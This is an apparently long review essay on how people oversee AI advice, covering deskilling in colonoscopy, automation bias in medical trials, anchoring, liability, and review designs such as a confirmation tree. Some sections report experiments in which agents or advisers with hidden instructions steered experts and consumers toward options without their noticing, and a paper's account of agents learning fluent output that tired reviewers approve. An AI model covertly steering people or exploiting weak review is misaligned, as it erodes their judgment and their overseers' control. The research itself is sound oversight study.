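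According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, later studies have confirmed the effect in trained radiologists and US airport security officers, and drivers are also less likely to notice road hazards when these are rare. Researchers disagree more about the cause. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that some of the misses may come from a motor habit, because people who press "absent" almost every time begin to press it too quickly. These misses should be easier to fix than failures to see the target. A radiologist who approves one draft after another could develop the same habit.

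Incentives help only to a limited extent. In the experiments in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, larger rewards for rare targets made people better at finding them, but when reward and frequency favoured different targets, frequency had the stronger effect. The effort model is therefore incomplete. Making reviewers care more about errors should improve their checking, but they may still miss some because they rarely see one.

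Wolfe and colleagues later tried seven remedies, including slower responses and searching in pairs. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that the only one to increase detection was short bursts in which targets were common and people received feedback. This remedy, which is similar to planting known errors among real cases, also led people to report more targets that weren't there. For a reviewer of an accurate AI, such false alarms could cancel the benefit.

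In all these experiments, people searched for an object or a signal. A reviewer of an AI draft instead looks for a mismatch between a text and an image, and the text describes what she should expect to see. That could make rare errors harder to notice than rare weapons in luggage, but these experiments did not test it.

### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

Deskilling is a slower version of the same process, in which a person loses unaided ability after a period of working with automation. A reviewer who checks less often gets less practice and may later fail to recognise an error even when she tries.

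The main clinical evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish clinics that in late 2021 began using AI to highlight possible growths. The software ran only on some days, so the study could compare examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

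The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4% of 648 examinations they did without AI afterwards. The fall of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. *Augmentation or erosion?* found no other study with direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians.

But nobody randomly chose which doctors would be exposed to AI, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel-screening programme in January 2022, so the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, argues in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that the heavier workload and resulting tiredness alone could have led doctors to find fewer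 adenomas. He also doubts that doctors with an average of more than 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests they may have changed their habits instead.

The results of examinations with AI are another reason to doubt that exposure to AI worsened doctors' unaided work. Doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, compared with 28.4% before they had any AI. Budzyń and colleagues infer that randomised trials may exaggerate the benefits of AI, because exposure to it worsens the doctors' unaided work in the comparison group. However, a heavier workload, or patients with fewer adenomas, would have lowered detection rates both with and without AI. The gap between 28.4% and 25.3% could also be due to chance.

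A few doctors may account for much of the decline. Among the 19 doctors, the five women's detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men's fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a drop that could be due to chance. The clinics with the highest rates beforehand also fell furthest, as expected if those rates had been high by luck. The number of advanced adenomas found, the more dangerous kind, stayed at about six per 100 examinations.

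Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, object to the word "deskilling". They argue that doctors may practise spotting growths less and give more attention to other parts of the examination, such as exposing the whole bowel wall. In their view, this becomes unsafe only if a hospital fails to preserve the skills it needs when the AI is absent or wrong. A final decider needs those same skills. In their reply to this and other letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori described their study as hypothesis-generating and asked for rigorous trials.

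*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, June 2026) was a stronger test. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they lost it. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. None of these differences was statistically significant. Yuichi Mori worked on both this study and the earlier one.

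The two results can both be right. The Polish doctors used AI on some days and not on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once the AI is gone. The Norwegian measure also excludes polyps under 5 millimetres, so it would miss a decline in finding only the smallest ones. The AI did not help the experienced Norwegian doctors, which may mean that they never relied on it. The result for that group is still compatible with a fall of about five percentage points.

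Pedersen and colleagues also describe a 2026 study by Okumura and others, which found no decline in unaided detection after AI was introduced. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas even improved faster. But the study ran for three years, long enough for doctors to improve through practice alone. The evidence for lasting deskilling among experienced doctors is therefore weak. A temporary decline during regular use is more plausible and could still matter, because a reviewer who works with AI every day is always in that period.

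### Skills that trainees never acquire

An experienced doctor whose attention has slipped may recover it after some practice without AI, but a trainee who has always worked with AI may never have developed the skill. *From de‐skilling to up‐skilling*, a 2026 opinion article, describes this as a particular danger for early-career physicians, who normally acquire their skills by doing the work. In another letter about the Polish study, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov worry that colonoscopy trainees will learn to wait for the software's markings instead of searching the bowel wall systematically. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes over less of the image when they had AI.

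The few studies of trainees do not support this so far. The Norwegian trial included seven less experienced doctors, who had performed between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies. They found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 31.9% of examinations before AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% afterwards. After adjusting for differences between the doctors, the rate afterwards was about the same as the rate before AI. The AI helped these doctors while they had it, but it apparently gave them no lasting skill and did them no clear harm. Three of the seven performed 25 or fewer examinations in the final phase, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect.

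Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that doctors who trained with AI later performed better than those who trained conventionally. But they looked back at the records of only six doctors, so differences in talent or supervision could explain the result.

The Norwegian doctors had all performed at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial, so it doesn't show what happens to people who learn with AI from their first day. Colonoscopy may also be a favourable case, because the software marks a spot on the screen and the trainee still has to steer the camera and judge what she sees. A trainee who starts from a finished X-ray report or piece of code can skip much more of the work.

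### Whether overseeing AI agents wears people down

This concern is greatest with AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks, such as writing and running code, and ask a person to approve some of the steps. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer" because the agent produces plans and actions faster than anyone can read them, so the user starts approving requests without much thought. She also does less of the work herself and gradually loses the knowledge needed to spot mistakes. The paper draws on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who pointed out in 1983 that automation leaves operators least prepared for the rare emergencies in which they have to take over.

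They also describe how poor review could make the agents worse. If developers train their systems to treat approvals as a sign of success, a tired user who approves any fluent plan rewards fluency. Later versions would then produce confident summaries that are easy to skim, and users would check them even less.

This position paper presents no new data, and some of its claims are much better supported than others. The claim about attention has the most support. It is consistent with the experiments on monitoring and rare targets, and with research on experienced programmers, who trusted an agent's plan to describe what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. The paper also quotes programmers who find supervising agents stultifying. These accounts are good evidence of boredom, but they do not measure how many errors people miss.

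The paper's evidence for the loss of skill comes from research into other kinds of automation and from studies of chatbots. One of these measured brain activity and found weaker connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Brain activity during assisted writing doesn't show whether those people would later write or judge an essay less well on their own. Mitchell and colleagues describe no experiment that tests the same people's ability to catch an agent's errors before and after months of supervising one. They call the training loop "potential", which is fair, because each step is plausible but they give no case of the whole loop occurring.

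They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that she has to authorise while it works, and that agents are improving too quickly for people to catch up. This is a good reason to expect overseeing an agent to be harder, but not to expect permanent damage to skills. The Norwegian trial gives some reason to hope that the damage isn't permanent, at least for doctors who stop using the AI. Someone who supervises agents all day has no such break, so even a reversible loss could last as long as she holds the job.

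## Whether reviewers who check will overrule the AI

A reviewer can stay alert, examine the evidence and reach the right answer, but still approve the AI's wrong answer instead of overruling it.

### Heart sounds and a failing AI

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 participants to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI. The paper calls them all physicians, but 18 (37.5%) were final-year medical students. Another 19 were residents, who practise under supervision, and 11 were experienced doctors.

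The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but they had edited its recommendations so that it got worse with each block of ten recordings. It was right on nine recordings in the first block, six in the second, five in the third and none in the fourth. Half of the recordings in each block were abnormal, and the researchers had piloted them to keep the blocks about equally difficult. In the last block they added another warning sign by pairing each sound with an image from a different recording.

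On the first ten recordings, participants' final answers were right 81% of the time. The AI alone was right 90% of the time, so participants would have done better by accepting all its recommendations. By the formula for final accuracy, they must have rejected between about 10% and 21% of its correct recommendations, depending on how often they caught its single error.

On average, participants classified 58% of the last ten cases correctly. The AI's recommendation was wrong in all ten, and there were only two possible answers, so every correct classification meant overruling the AI. Participants therefore caught 58% of its errors, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. The standard deviation across participants was 25 percentage points. If everyone had been equally likely to catch each error, chance would have produced a standard deviation of only about 16 points, so some participants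 were probably much more willing to overrule the AI than others.

Few of them realised that the AI had become less reliable. Afterwards, only six people (12.5%) mentioned it unprompted. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 37.5% said they had noticed. Average trust in the AI fell from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale, while its accuracy fell from 90% to zero.

### Giving up a right answer

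Half of the participants worked under cognitive forcing, which requires reviewers to commit to their own answer before they see the AI's. These participants listened to a recording, classified it, saw the AI's recommendation, could listen again, and gave a final answer. The other half saw the recommendation before they heard the recording. Schlicker and colleagues expected the group that answered first to catch more of the AI's errors, as earlier experiments on other tasks had suggested.

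In the last block, participants who answered first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. This difference could be due to chance (a simple test on the published averages gives p ≈ 0.09), so it is weak evidence that cognitive forcing does harm, but there was no sign of the expected benefit.

The 24 participants' first answers, given without the AI, did not become significantly less accurate from block to block, and in the last three blocks they were more accurate than the final answers. In the last block the AI was always wrong, so it contradicted participants only when their first answers were right. The drop in accuracy between first and final answers therefore came from people who had done the checking that automation bias is supposed to displace, classified the sound correctly, and then changed their minds.

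In an earlier experiment, experts who scored teaching videos mostly kept their own ratings after seeing a wrong AI score, but their first rating stood unless they changed it. Participants in the heart-sound study had to classify each recording again, which may have made switching easier.

Schlicker and colleagues suggest that oversight could count as successful if the final answers are either more accurate than the AI alone or no less accurate than those of unaided people. On the first ten recordings, participants were not more accurate than the AI. On the other thirty, after the AI's accuracy had dropped to 60% or less, they were more accurate than the AI but less accurate than unaided people.

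Schlicker and colleagues note that they cannot rule out order effects, because the AI's reliability fell quickly and in the same order for every participant. Real malfunctions may be subtler or intermittent. They also cannot separate the effect of the wrong recommendations in the last block from that of the mismatched images. The mismatch is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because participants saw the same mismatched image before and after the recommendation, but it may have made them less sure of what they had heard.

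Participants also judged a single sound in a quiet room, with no patient to examine and almost no clinical information. A doctor who knew the patient's history might have better reason to overrule the software, though she would have less time and more distractions. The researchers found the same pattern when they controlled for experience, but with only 11 experienced doctors they could easily have missed a moderate difference.

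### Believing the stated accuracy

Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that participants gave up right answers to an AI that was wrong every time because its stated accuracy of 96% led them to doubt themselves instead of the AI. Among those who answered first, confidence in their unaided answers fell over the four blocks, though those answers did not become less accurate.

Anyone who believes the figure has good reason to defer. Take a doctor who is right about 75% of heart sounds, a number chosen for illustration, and whose mistakes are independent of the AI's. When the two disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right:

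AI right, doctor wrong: 0.96 × 0.25 = 0.24

Doctor right, AI wrong: 0.04 × 0.75 = 0.03

The AI would be right in eight disagreements out of nine, so she should normally defer to it. But if its accuracy has dropped to 50%, only the AI is right in 12.5% of cases and only she is right in 37.5%, so she is right in three disagreements out of four. If she still deferred, she would be reasoning correctly from an outdated accuracy figure.

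She could discover the problem by counting disagreements. In every 100 recordings, she should expect to disagree with the AI on about 27 if it is 96% accurate, 50 if it is 50% accurate, and 75 if it is always wrong. But if disagreements rise, the AI may have got worse or the recordings may have become harder for her. If she trusts the 96% figure, she will lean towards the second explanation and lose confidence in her own ear, as the participants did.

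The EU has providers declare a system's accuracy in the instructions for use. Hospitals need that figure, but providers measure it before sale. If the software later develops a fault or is used on a different kind of patient, the old figure could lead a doctor to distrust her own reading just when she should rely on it.

### Moving partway towards the AI

A reviewer who only partly gives up her own view can still end up with a wrong answer. In the pathology experiment mentioned earlier, *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), experts estimated the share of tumour cells in 20 images alone, and again two weeks later with the AI's figure on the screen. The researchers counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum that one kind of DNA test requires. If a pathologist puts a sample above that line when it is below, the test may wrongly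 come back negative.

The experts' second estimates were close to an average of their first estimate and the AI's. A statistical model of the second estimates gave a weight of 0.55 to the expert's first estimate and 0.44 to the AI's. Suppose the true share is 22%, an expert's first estimate is 20% and the AI shows 40%. If she averages the two, she writes 30%, and her correct judgment about the threshold becomes a wrong one, even though she never accepted the AI's number.

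Psychologists call this anchoring. People's answers shift towards a number they see before deciding, even when the number is a poor guide. Rosbach and colleagues found that the effect was weaker but still present when the AI's estimate was inaccurate.

In 38 of the 560 AI-assisted estimates, or about 7%, an expert who had been right went wrong after receiving wrong advice. The rate must have been higher among only those estimates where the expert had been right and the advice was wrong, because the 560 also include estimates where the AI was right or the expert had already been wrong. But the advice may not have caused all 38 changes. Nobody repeated the task without the AI, and people who estimate the same image twice, two weeks apart, will sometimes cross the 25% line without any advice.

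Averaging is also a sensible way to use a second opinion, and here it reduced the experts' average error. Without time pressure, the error fell from 13.6 percentage points alone to 11.7 with the AI. With a ten-second countdown, it fell from 15.3 to 12.2. How far the experts moved toward the AI's estimate is therefore a poor measure of bias on its own, because averaging produced both the improvements and the new mistakes.

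Time pressure increased the AI's weight in the final figure from 0.41 to 0.48. The number of correct judgments overturned was 19 in each condition, but the average error in those cases rose from 19.4 to 27.8 points. With so few cases, the increase could be due to chance, although it is what one would expect if people rely more on the AI's figure when hurried. A countdown also only roughly imitates the pressure in a busy laboratory, which comes from the backlog of cases.

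More experienced experts relied on the AI less, but experience does not always protect people from anchoring. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes a study in which researchers showed estate agents property listings with manipulated prices. The agents averaged seven to nine years of experience, yet the listed price affected them as strongly as it affected students. The students admitted this, while the agents largely denied it and said they had relied on the property's features and their professional judgment.

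### Wrong advice from any source

A language model's answer includes reasons as well as a verdict, so a doctor who makes a mistake after reading it may have been misled by its content rather than its authority. In a randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues, physicians who had been trained in AI could consult a chatbot's advice while diagnosing written cases. The researchers planted errors in some of the advice for one group, and that group's diagnostic reasoning was less accurate.

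Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that any wrong information would have the same effect. A doctor who reads a false statement in a textbook or a colleague's referral letter will also reason less well, so comparing right and wrong chatbot advice does not isolate a bias towards machines.

The objection is sound but limited. To isolate the effect of the source, researchers must hold the wrong advice constant and change only its label. Two experiments described earlier did this. The AI label made advice more persuasive in the cooperation game, but it affected the Greek teachers only when the marks were too harsh. The label can therefore matter, but much of the harm from wrong advice is probably unrelated to it.

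The objection applies only partly to the heart-sound trial, because the AI's recommendation was a single word, "normal" or "abnormal", and gave participants no false facts about the patient. Those who switched their answers had only the AI's verdict and reputation as reasons to do so, though a respected cardiologist's verdict might have influenced them just as much.

The distinction hardly matters for estimating how many errors will get past a hospital's doctors, but it matters more for choosing a remedy. A warning about automation bias, like the one envisaged in Article 14 of the AI Act, can only address misplaced trust in the AI. If a false statement misleads doctors whatever its source, they need another way to check it, such as the original test result.

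### Analysts and an agent with a preference

In all the experiments so far, the advice could be wrong. Much professional work also involves choices with no single right answer, where a person can defer to the AI without making a mistake. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that experts who hand work to an AI agent still make the decisions that matter.

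In the underlying paper, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, tested this on 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what effect a programme or treatment has had. Each analyst worked for about an hour with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, on data from a fictional farming cooperative. The task was to estimate whether an advisory service had made farms more productive, and to recommend extending or ending it. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists the five decisions along the way, each with two defensible options:

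| Decision | Options |
|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost |
| Method of comparison | Adjusted levels, or changes over time (difference-in-differences) |
| Farms covered | The full membership, or enrolled farms only |
| Weighting | By production, or every farm equally |
| Recommendation | Extend the service, or end it |

A coin flip determined which option the agent would favour for each analyst and each decision, and the analysts did not know this. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the agent had a hidden instruction to argue for that option honestly, never falsify data, and change its position if the data clearly supported the other option.

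On the first four decisions, the analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The agent's support for an option raised the share of analysts who chose it by 72 percentage points. If no analyst chose an option because the agent favoured the other one, the coin flip determined about 72% of these decisions.

In 39% of decisions, the analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. In 77%, the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a side, so many analysts probably had no opinion to defend. But even analysts who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed. Neither research experience nor trust in AI reliably changed how much influence the agent had, according to the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, in *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026).

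Afterwards, 77% of the analysts repeated at least one of the agent's arguments when they justified their choices, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. An auditor reading these justifications would have found competent reasons for each choice but little sign of the agent's influence.

None of this shows that the analysts made mistakes, because both options were defensible. For the same reason, nobody can calculate a catch rate. Following the agent when the options were so close may have been reasonable for people who knew the methods but were new to farming. The agent also improved the work. 凤凰网 reports that 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it, and that the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. An employer might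 gladly accept the agent's tendency to favor certain statistical methods in return for fewer flaws and faster work.

The agent had less influence on the final recommendation. When it favoured an option, the share of analysts who chose that option rose by 17 percentage points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). People may resist influence more on a decision they regard as theirs. However, in an exploratory analysis, the agent's assigned preferences on the four earlier decisions correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. If that result holds up, a rule that reserves the final decision for a person may protect the step where the agent has the least direct influence, after the agent has already shaped the analysis behind that decision.

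The main limitation is that the researchers told the agent to take sides and used a single task with invented data. Almost a third of the analysts had at most two years of professional experience, and the researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started. But agents favor some options even without instructions. In a separate check, an agent with no assigned side chose the same five options in 91% of runs. If ten analysts each consult that agent, their reports may therefore match and provide little more evidence than a single report.

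### The pull of a one-sided case

The agent did not deceive anyone in the trial. Herdağdelen and colleagues attribute its influence to "making the case for only one option" (quoted in KIberblick). It rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option. Someone who hears one good argument and no reply to it has a reason to agree, and may later remember the argument as her own.

When the adviser has bad aims, the same influence leads people to worse choices. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues with 233 members of the public. Participants rated four options for an everyday decision, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a friend, before and after consulting an AI adviser. One option was best by design, but some advisers had a hidden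 goal of promoting a worse one.

Those advisers raised the odds that people would prefer the worse option by roughly five to eight times. In the financial decisions, the shift was as large as 38 percentage points. Most participants still called the advice helpful. For financial decisions, 86.8% and 78.9% of those who consulted the two kinds of misaligned adviser said so, compared with 97.5% of those who consulted a neutral one.

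The participants were consumers asking for help, and professionals trained to review recommendations might resist better. But some answers in this experiment really were worse, which fills a gap in the trial with analysts. The experiment also counts against using satisfaction surveys to decide whether an adviser is safe. To someone reviewing AI advice, a fluent argument for a wrong answer can look like the result of a check. Unless she goes back to the evidence, she may feel that she has examined the question when she has only followed one side of it.

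### Legal risk as a reason to agree

A doctor who is confident that the AI is wrong may still accept its advice because she fears a lawsuit. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026), published by Axios in November, describes experiments with mock jurors by Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues. The main study appeared in the journal NEJM AI, and Brown University had described it more than a year earlier in *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025).

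Participants read about a radiologist sued for malpractice after missing either a brain bleed or lung cancer on a CT scan. The patient with the brain bleed suffered irreversible brain damage, and the patient with lung cancer died. The researchers varied what an AI had found on the same scan.

Half of the participants sided with the patient when the radiologist and the AI had both missed the brain bleed, compared with 72.9% when the AI had flagged it. In the lung cancer case, 78.7% sided with the patient when the AI had flagged the tumour, again more than when it had agreed with the radiologist. The radiologist's mistake and the patient's injury were the same within each case, so the AI's disagreement made her look more culpable.

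The jurors' reaction is understandable. A flag gives a radiologist a specific reason to look again, so a radiologist who wrongly dismisses it has ignored a warning. But jurors may give the warning too much weight if they don't know how often the software raises false alarms. Bettelheim reports that fewer participants ruled against the doctor when they had data on the AI's error rate. When the AI had also missed the bleed, telling participants how often its all-clear results were wrong reduced the share siding with the patient from half to a third.

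Radiologists have more to fear legally from dismissing a flag than from acting on it, because patients don't sue over a false alarm that their doctor rightly ignored. Bernstein worries that doctors will order unnecessary scans to protect themselves. The legal risk also discourages radiologists from cancelling needless recalls, which accounted for all the good the radiologist did in the hypothetical breast-screening program described earlier.

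Other experiments suggest the same. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, gave each of 2,000 US adults one of four stories in which a patient was harmed after a doctor accepted or rejected an AI's advice to provide standard or nonstandard care. Reviewing the American evidence, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, write that lay jurors are more likely to hold physicians liable for rejecting AI recommendations. Lawyers had worried that fear of liability would instead stop doctors from following AI at all.

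How much this affects real decisions is uncertain. Mock jurors read a short summary instead of sitting through a trial with expert witnesses, and courts have set few precedents on AI and malpractice in fields like radiology. The experiments also measure what jurors think, not whether doctors override the AI less often because of it. Still, even without a precedent, a doctor can feel pressure to follow the AI if she imagines a lawyer asking why she ignored it.

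A follow-up experiment suggests that the order of work can reduce the risk. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, a study with 282 participants, again used a case involving a possible brain bleed. According to The American Journal of Managed Care (2026), it compared two radiologists who found no bleed although the AI had flagged an abnormality. One read the scan once, and the other read it first without the AI and then with it. Jurors sided with the patient less often when the radiologist had read the scan twice.

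That second procedure closely resembles the cognitive forcing in the heart-sound trial, which did not help people catch the AI's errors. Both radiologists in the jurors' story reached the same conclusion. A hospital could therefore adopt double reading and gain legal protection without improving accuracy. Double reading might help indirectly if having a record of her own first reading makes a radiologist feel safer overruling the software, but the experiment did not test that.

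The American Medical Association, the largest US physicians' group, wants legislators to go further. *Docs want legal shield from AI errors* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that in November the group called for federal and state laws to protect doctors from liability when AI products injure patients. The group also wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations. The effect on overrides would depend on how the laws were worded. A law that protected doctors who follow wrong advice, but not those who reject right advice, would make agreeing with the AI even safer for them.

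## Changes to the review step that have been tested

Hospitals and courts can make it easier to correct an AI without waiting for new liability laws. They can change who answers first, send disagreements to another person, show reviewers the evidence behind a recommendation, or warn them about mistakes. Researchers have tested each of these changes, mostly with AI that was wrong much more often than the best current systems.

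### Answering before the AI

Cognitive forcing targets the first two steps in a correction, because a reviewer who must give her own answer before seeing the AI's has to examine the case. The best-known early support came from Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos, who reported in 2021 that it can reduce overreliance on AI. Later results are mixed. The heart-sound trial showed no benefit, and a trial with doctors slightly favoured showing the AI's answer first.

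Everett, Bunning and colleagues had 70 US doctors diagnose written cases with a customised version of GPT-4 (*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*). One group saw the AI's diagnoses before giving their own, and the other answered first. The software then showed both groups where the doctor and the AI agreed and disagreed, with comments on each diagnosis.

Doctors who answered first scored 75% on their own and 82% after seeing the AI's analysis. Those who saw the analysis first scored 85%, and the AI alone averaged 87%. The difference between the two groups' final scores could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that matter most to a patient, doctors who saw the analysis first scored 8.9 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16). Answering first took 688 seconds per case, compared with 631 for seeing the analysis first. That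 difference could also be due to chance, but it grew to a statistically significant 92 seconds when the researchers excluded six doctors who had not followed the instructions.

Everett and colleagues planted no errors in the AI's advice and did not report how many of the AI's own errors each group caught. Doctors can raise their score by deferring to an AI that averages 87%, so the AI-first group's better results don't show that its doctors reviewed the advice more carefully.

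When doctors in the trial answered first, they pasted their answers into the software along with the case, and the AI probably borrowed from them. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor went first, compared with 3% when the AI did. Part of this gap may exist because doctors who had already seen the AI's list deliberately added other possibilities. But if the AI is repeating the doctor's diagnoses, its agreement gives false reassurance. A hospital could avoid this by withholding the doctor's answer from the AI until it has finished.

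In both trials, the person who had answered first also had to settle any disagreement with the AI. Answering first doesn't show which answer is right. Participants in the heart-sound trial gave up correct answers, but people can also keep wrong ones. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, reanalysed ten sets of data on people working with and without AI advice. When the AI disagreed with people's own judgment, they adopted its answer only 34% of the time if it was right, and kept their own 80% of the time if it was wrong. This reluctance to switch loses more correct answers as the AI becomes more accurate.

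### Sending disagreements to another person

Berger and colleagues propose using a fixed rule instead of having the first reviewer decide whether to overrule the AI. In their "hybrid confirmation tree", a person and an AI each answer a yes-or-no question without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, their answer is final. If they disagree, a second person gives the final answer, also without seeing the AI's. Either way, at least one person has reached the final answer independently.

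Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time, each person is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. In 1,000 cases:

- The first person and the AI agree on 740 answers, of which 720 are right and 20 are wrong.
- In 80 cases the first person is right and the AI is wrong. The second person sides with the first in 64 of them.
- In 180 cases the AI is right and the first person is wrong. The second person sides with the AI in 144 of them.

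The final answer is right in 928 cases, compared with 900 for the AI alone, and the second person has to judge 260 cases.

The tree overrides the AI only when both people disagree with it. If each person is right with probability p, the catch rate is therefore p² and the false-override rate is (1 − p)². Putting these into the break-even condition gives:

p²/(1 − p)² > a/(1 − a)

The tree overrides the AI's answer only if two people reject it. For the tree to beat a 90% accurate AI working alone, each person has to be right more than 75% of the time. With a 99% accurate AI, each has to be right more than about 91% of the time. A single reviewer who always insisted on her own answer would have to be more than 99% accurate to beat that AI. The AI Act's two-person rule works differently, requiring two people to confirm a face match before anyone acts on it.

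This advantage depends on people and the AI making different mistakes. When the first person makes the same mistake as the AI, they agree and nobody looks at the case again. Suppose the AI is 99% accurate, so it makes 100 errors in 10,000 cases, and each person is 92% accurate. If their mistakes are independent, the tree corrects about 85 of the AI's errors and changes about 63 right answers to wrong ones. If people also find the cases the AI gets wrong hard, and each person gets only half of them right, the tree corrects 25 errors and changes about 57 right answers to wrong ones, which makes it worse than the AI alone.

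Berger and colleagues found signs of such overlap. Their data covered more than 41,000 judgments on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfake videos and predicting rearrests. They simulated the tree by combining the answers of people who had worked without AI. The tree was more accurate than people with AI advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. However, the second person rejected the AI's wrong answers only 47% of the time, whereas 80% of people kept their own answers when wrong advice contradicted them.

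The tree was still more accurate overall than people with AI advice, because the second person sided with the AI 71% of the time when it was right. In 100 typical cases, the AI disagreed with the first person in about 34, and it was right in about 21 of those and wrong in about 13. People with AI advice would get about 18 of the 34 right, and the tree would get about 21 right. The tree therefore improved accuracy but let more of the AI's errors through. That suits an organisation that wants the most right answers, but not a regulator that wants human review to catch the AI's failures.

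The tree sent 20% to 49% of cases to a second person. Berger and colleagues suggest saving the most skilled people for this role, since they would see only the disputed cases. The first person must work without the AI's help, so a radiologist would lose the time she saves by starting from a draft. Agreement also has no simple definition for a report with many possible findings. Because the tree was a simulation, it can't show whether people would take less care if they knew a colleague might decide the case.

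### Explanations that persuade

Another change keeps the same order of work but gives the reviewer reasons for the AI's recommendation. It is meant to help with the second link, noticing the error, on the theory that a wrong recommendation will come with visibly bad reasons.

In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues describe an online experiment with 200 people. Participants judged whether each of 12 used cars was worth more than $15,000, then saw an AI's answer and could change their own. About half of them also saw how much each feature of the car had raised or lowered the AI's estimate. On average, participants switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one in 1.0 of the 12 tasks, and from a wrong answer to the AI's right one in 0.6.

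The paper concludes that explanations can increase harmful reliance. People who saw explanations rated the AI as more transparent. Those who found it more transparent also tended to trust it more and hold it more responsible for the result, and both attitudes were associated with more harmful switches. Among people with the same levels of trust and the same view of who was responsible, those who found the AI more transparent made fewer harmful switches.

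The experiment gives reason to suspect that explanations persuade people without helping them spot errors, but it doesn't establish that explanations made decisions worse. The researchers randomised only the explanations, and the correlation between seeing them and making harmful switches was 0.105, which could easily be due to chance in a sample of 200. They measured trust and responsibility after the tasks, so some participants may have reported trusting the AI because they had just followed it.

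How an AI explains its advice may matter more than whether it gives an explanation at all. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. Some had no AI help. Others saw one of three kinds of GPT-4 output: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with a short justification for each, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over no help. The plain diagnosis and the list produced smaller gains that could be due to chance.

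When GPT-4's top diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who saw a list of five diagnoses still gave the top one 63% to 80% of the time, depending on whether the justification was also wrong. They gave the wrong diagnosis about 30% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 25% to 31% of the time with the plain diagnosis, so step-by-step reasoning did not help them reject more wrong answers than a plain diagnosis did. The list seems to have led radiologists to accept more wrong answers, perhaps because five named options look like a complete set. Part of the benefit of step-by-step reasoning may have come from better advice, because GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when asked to reason in steps and in 75% when it was not.

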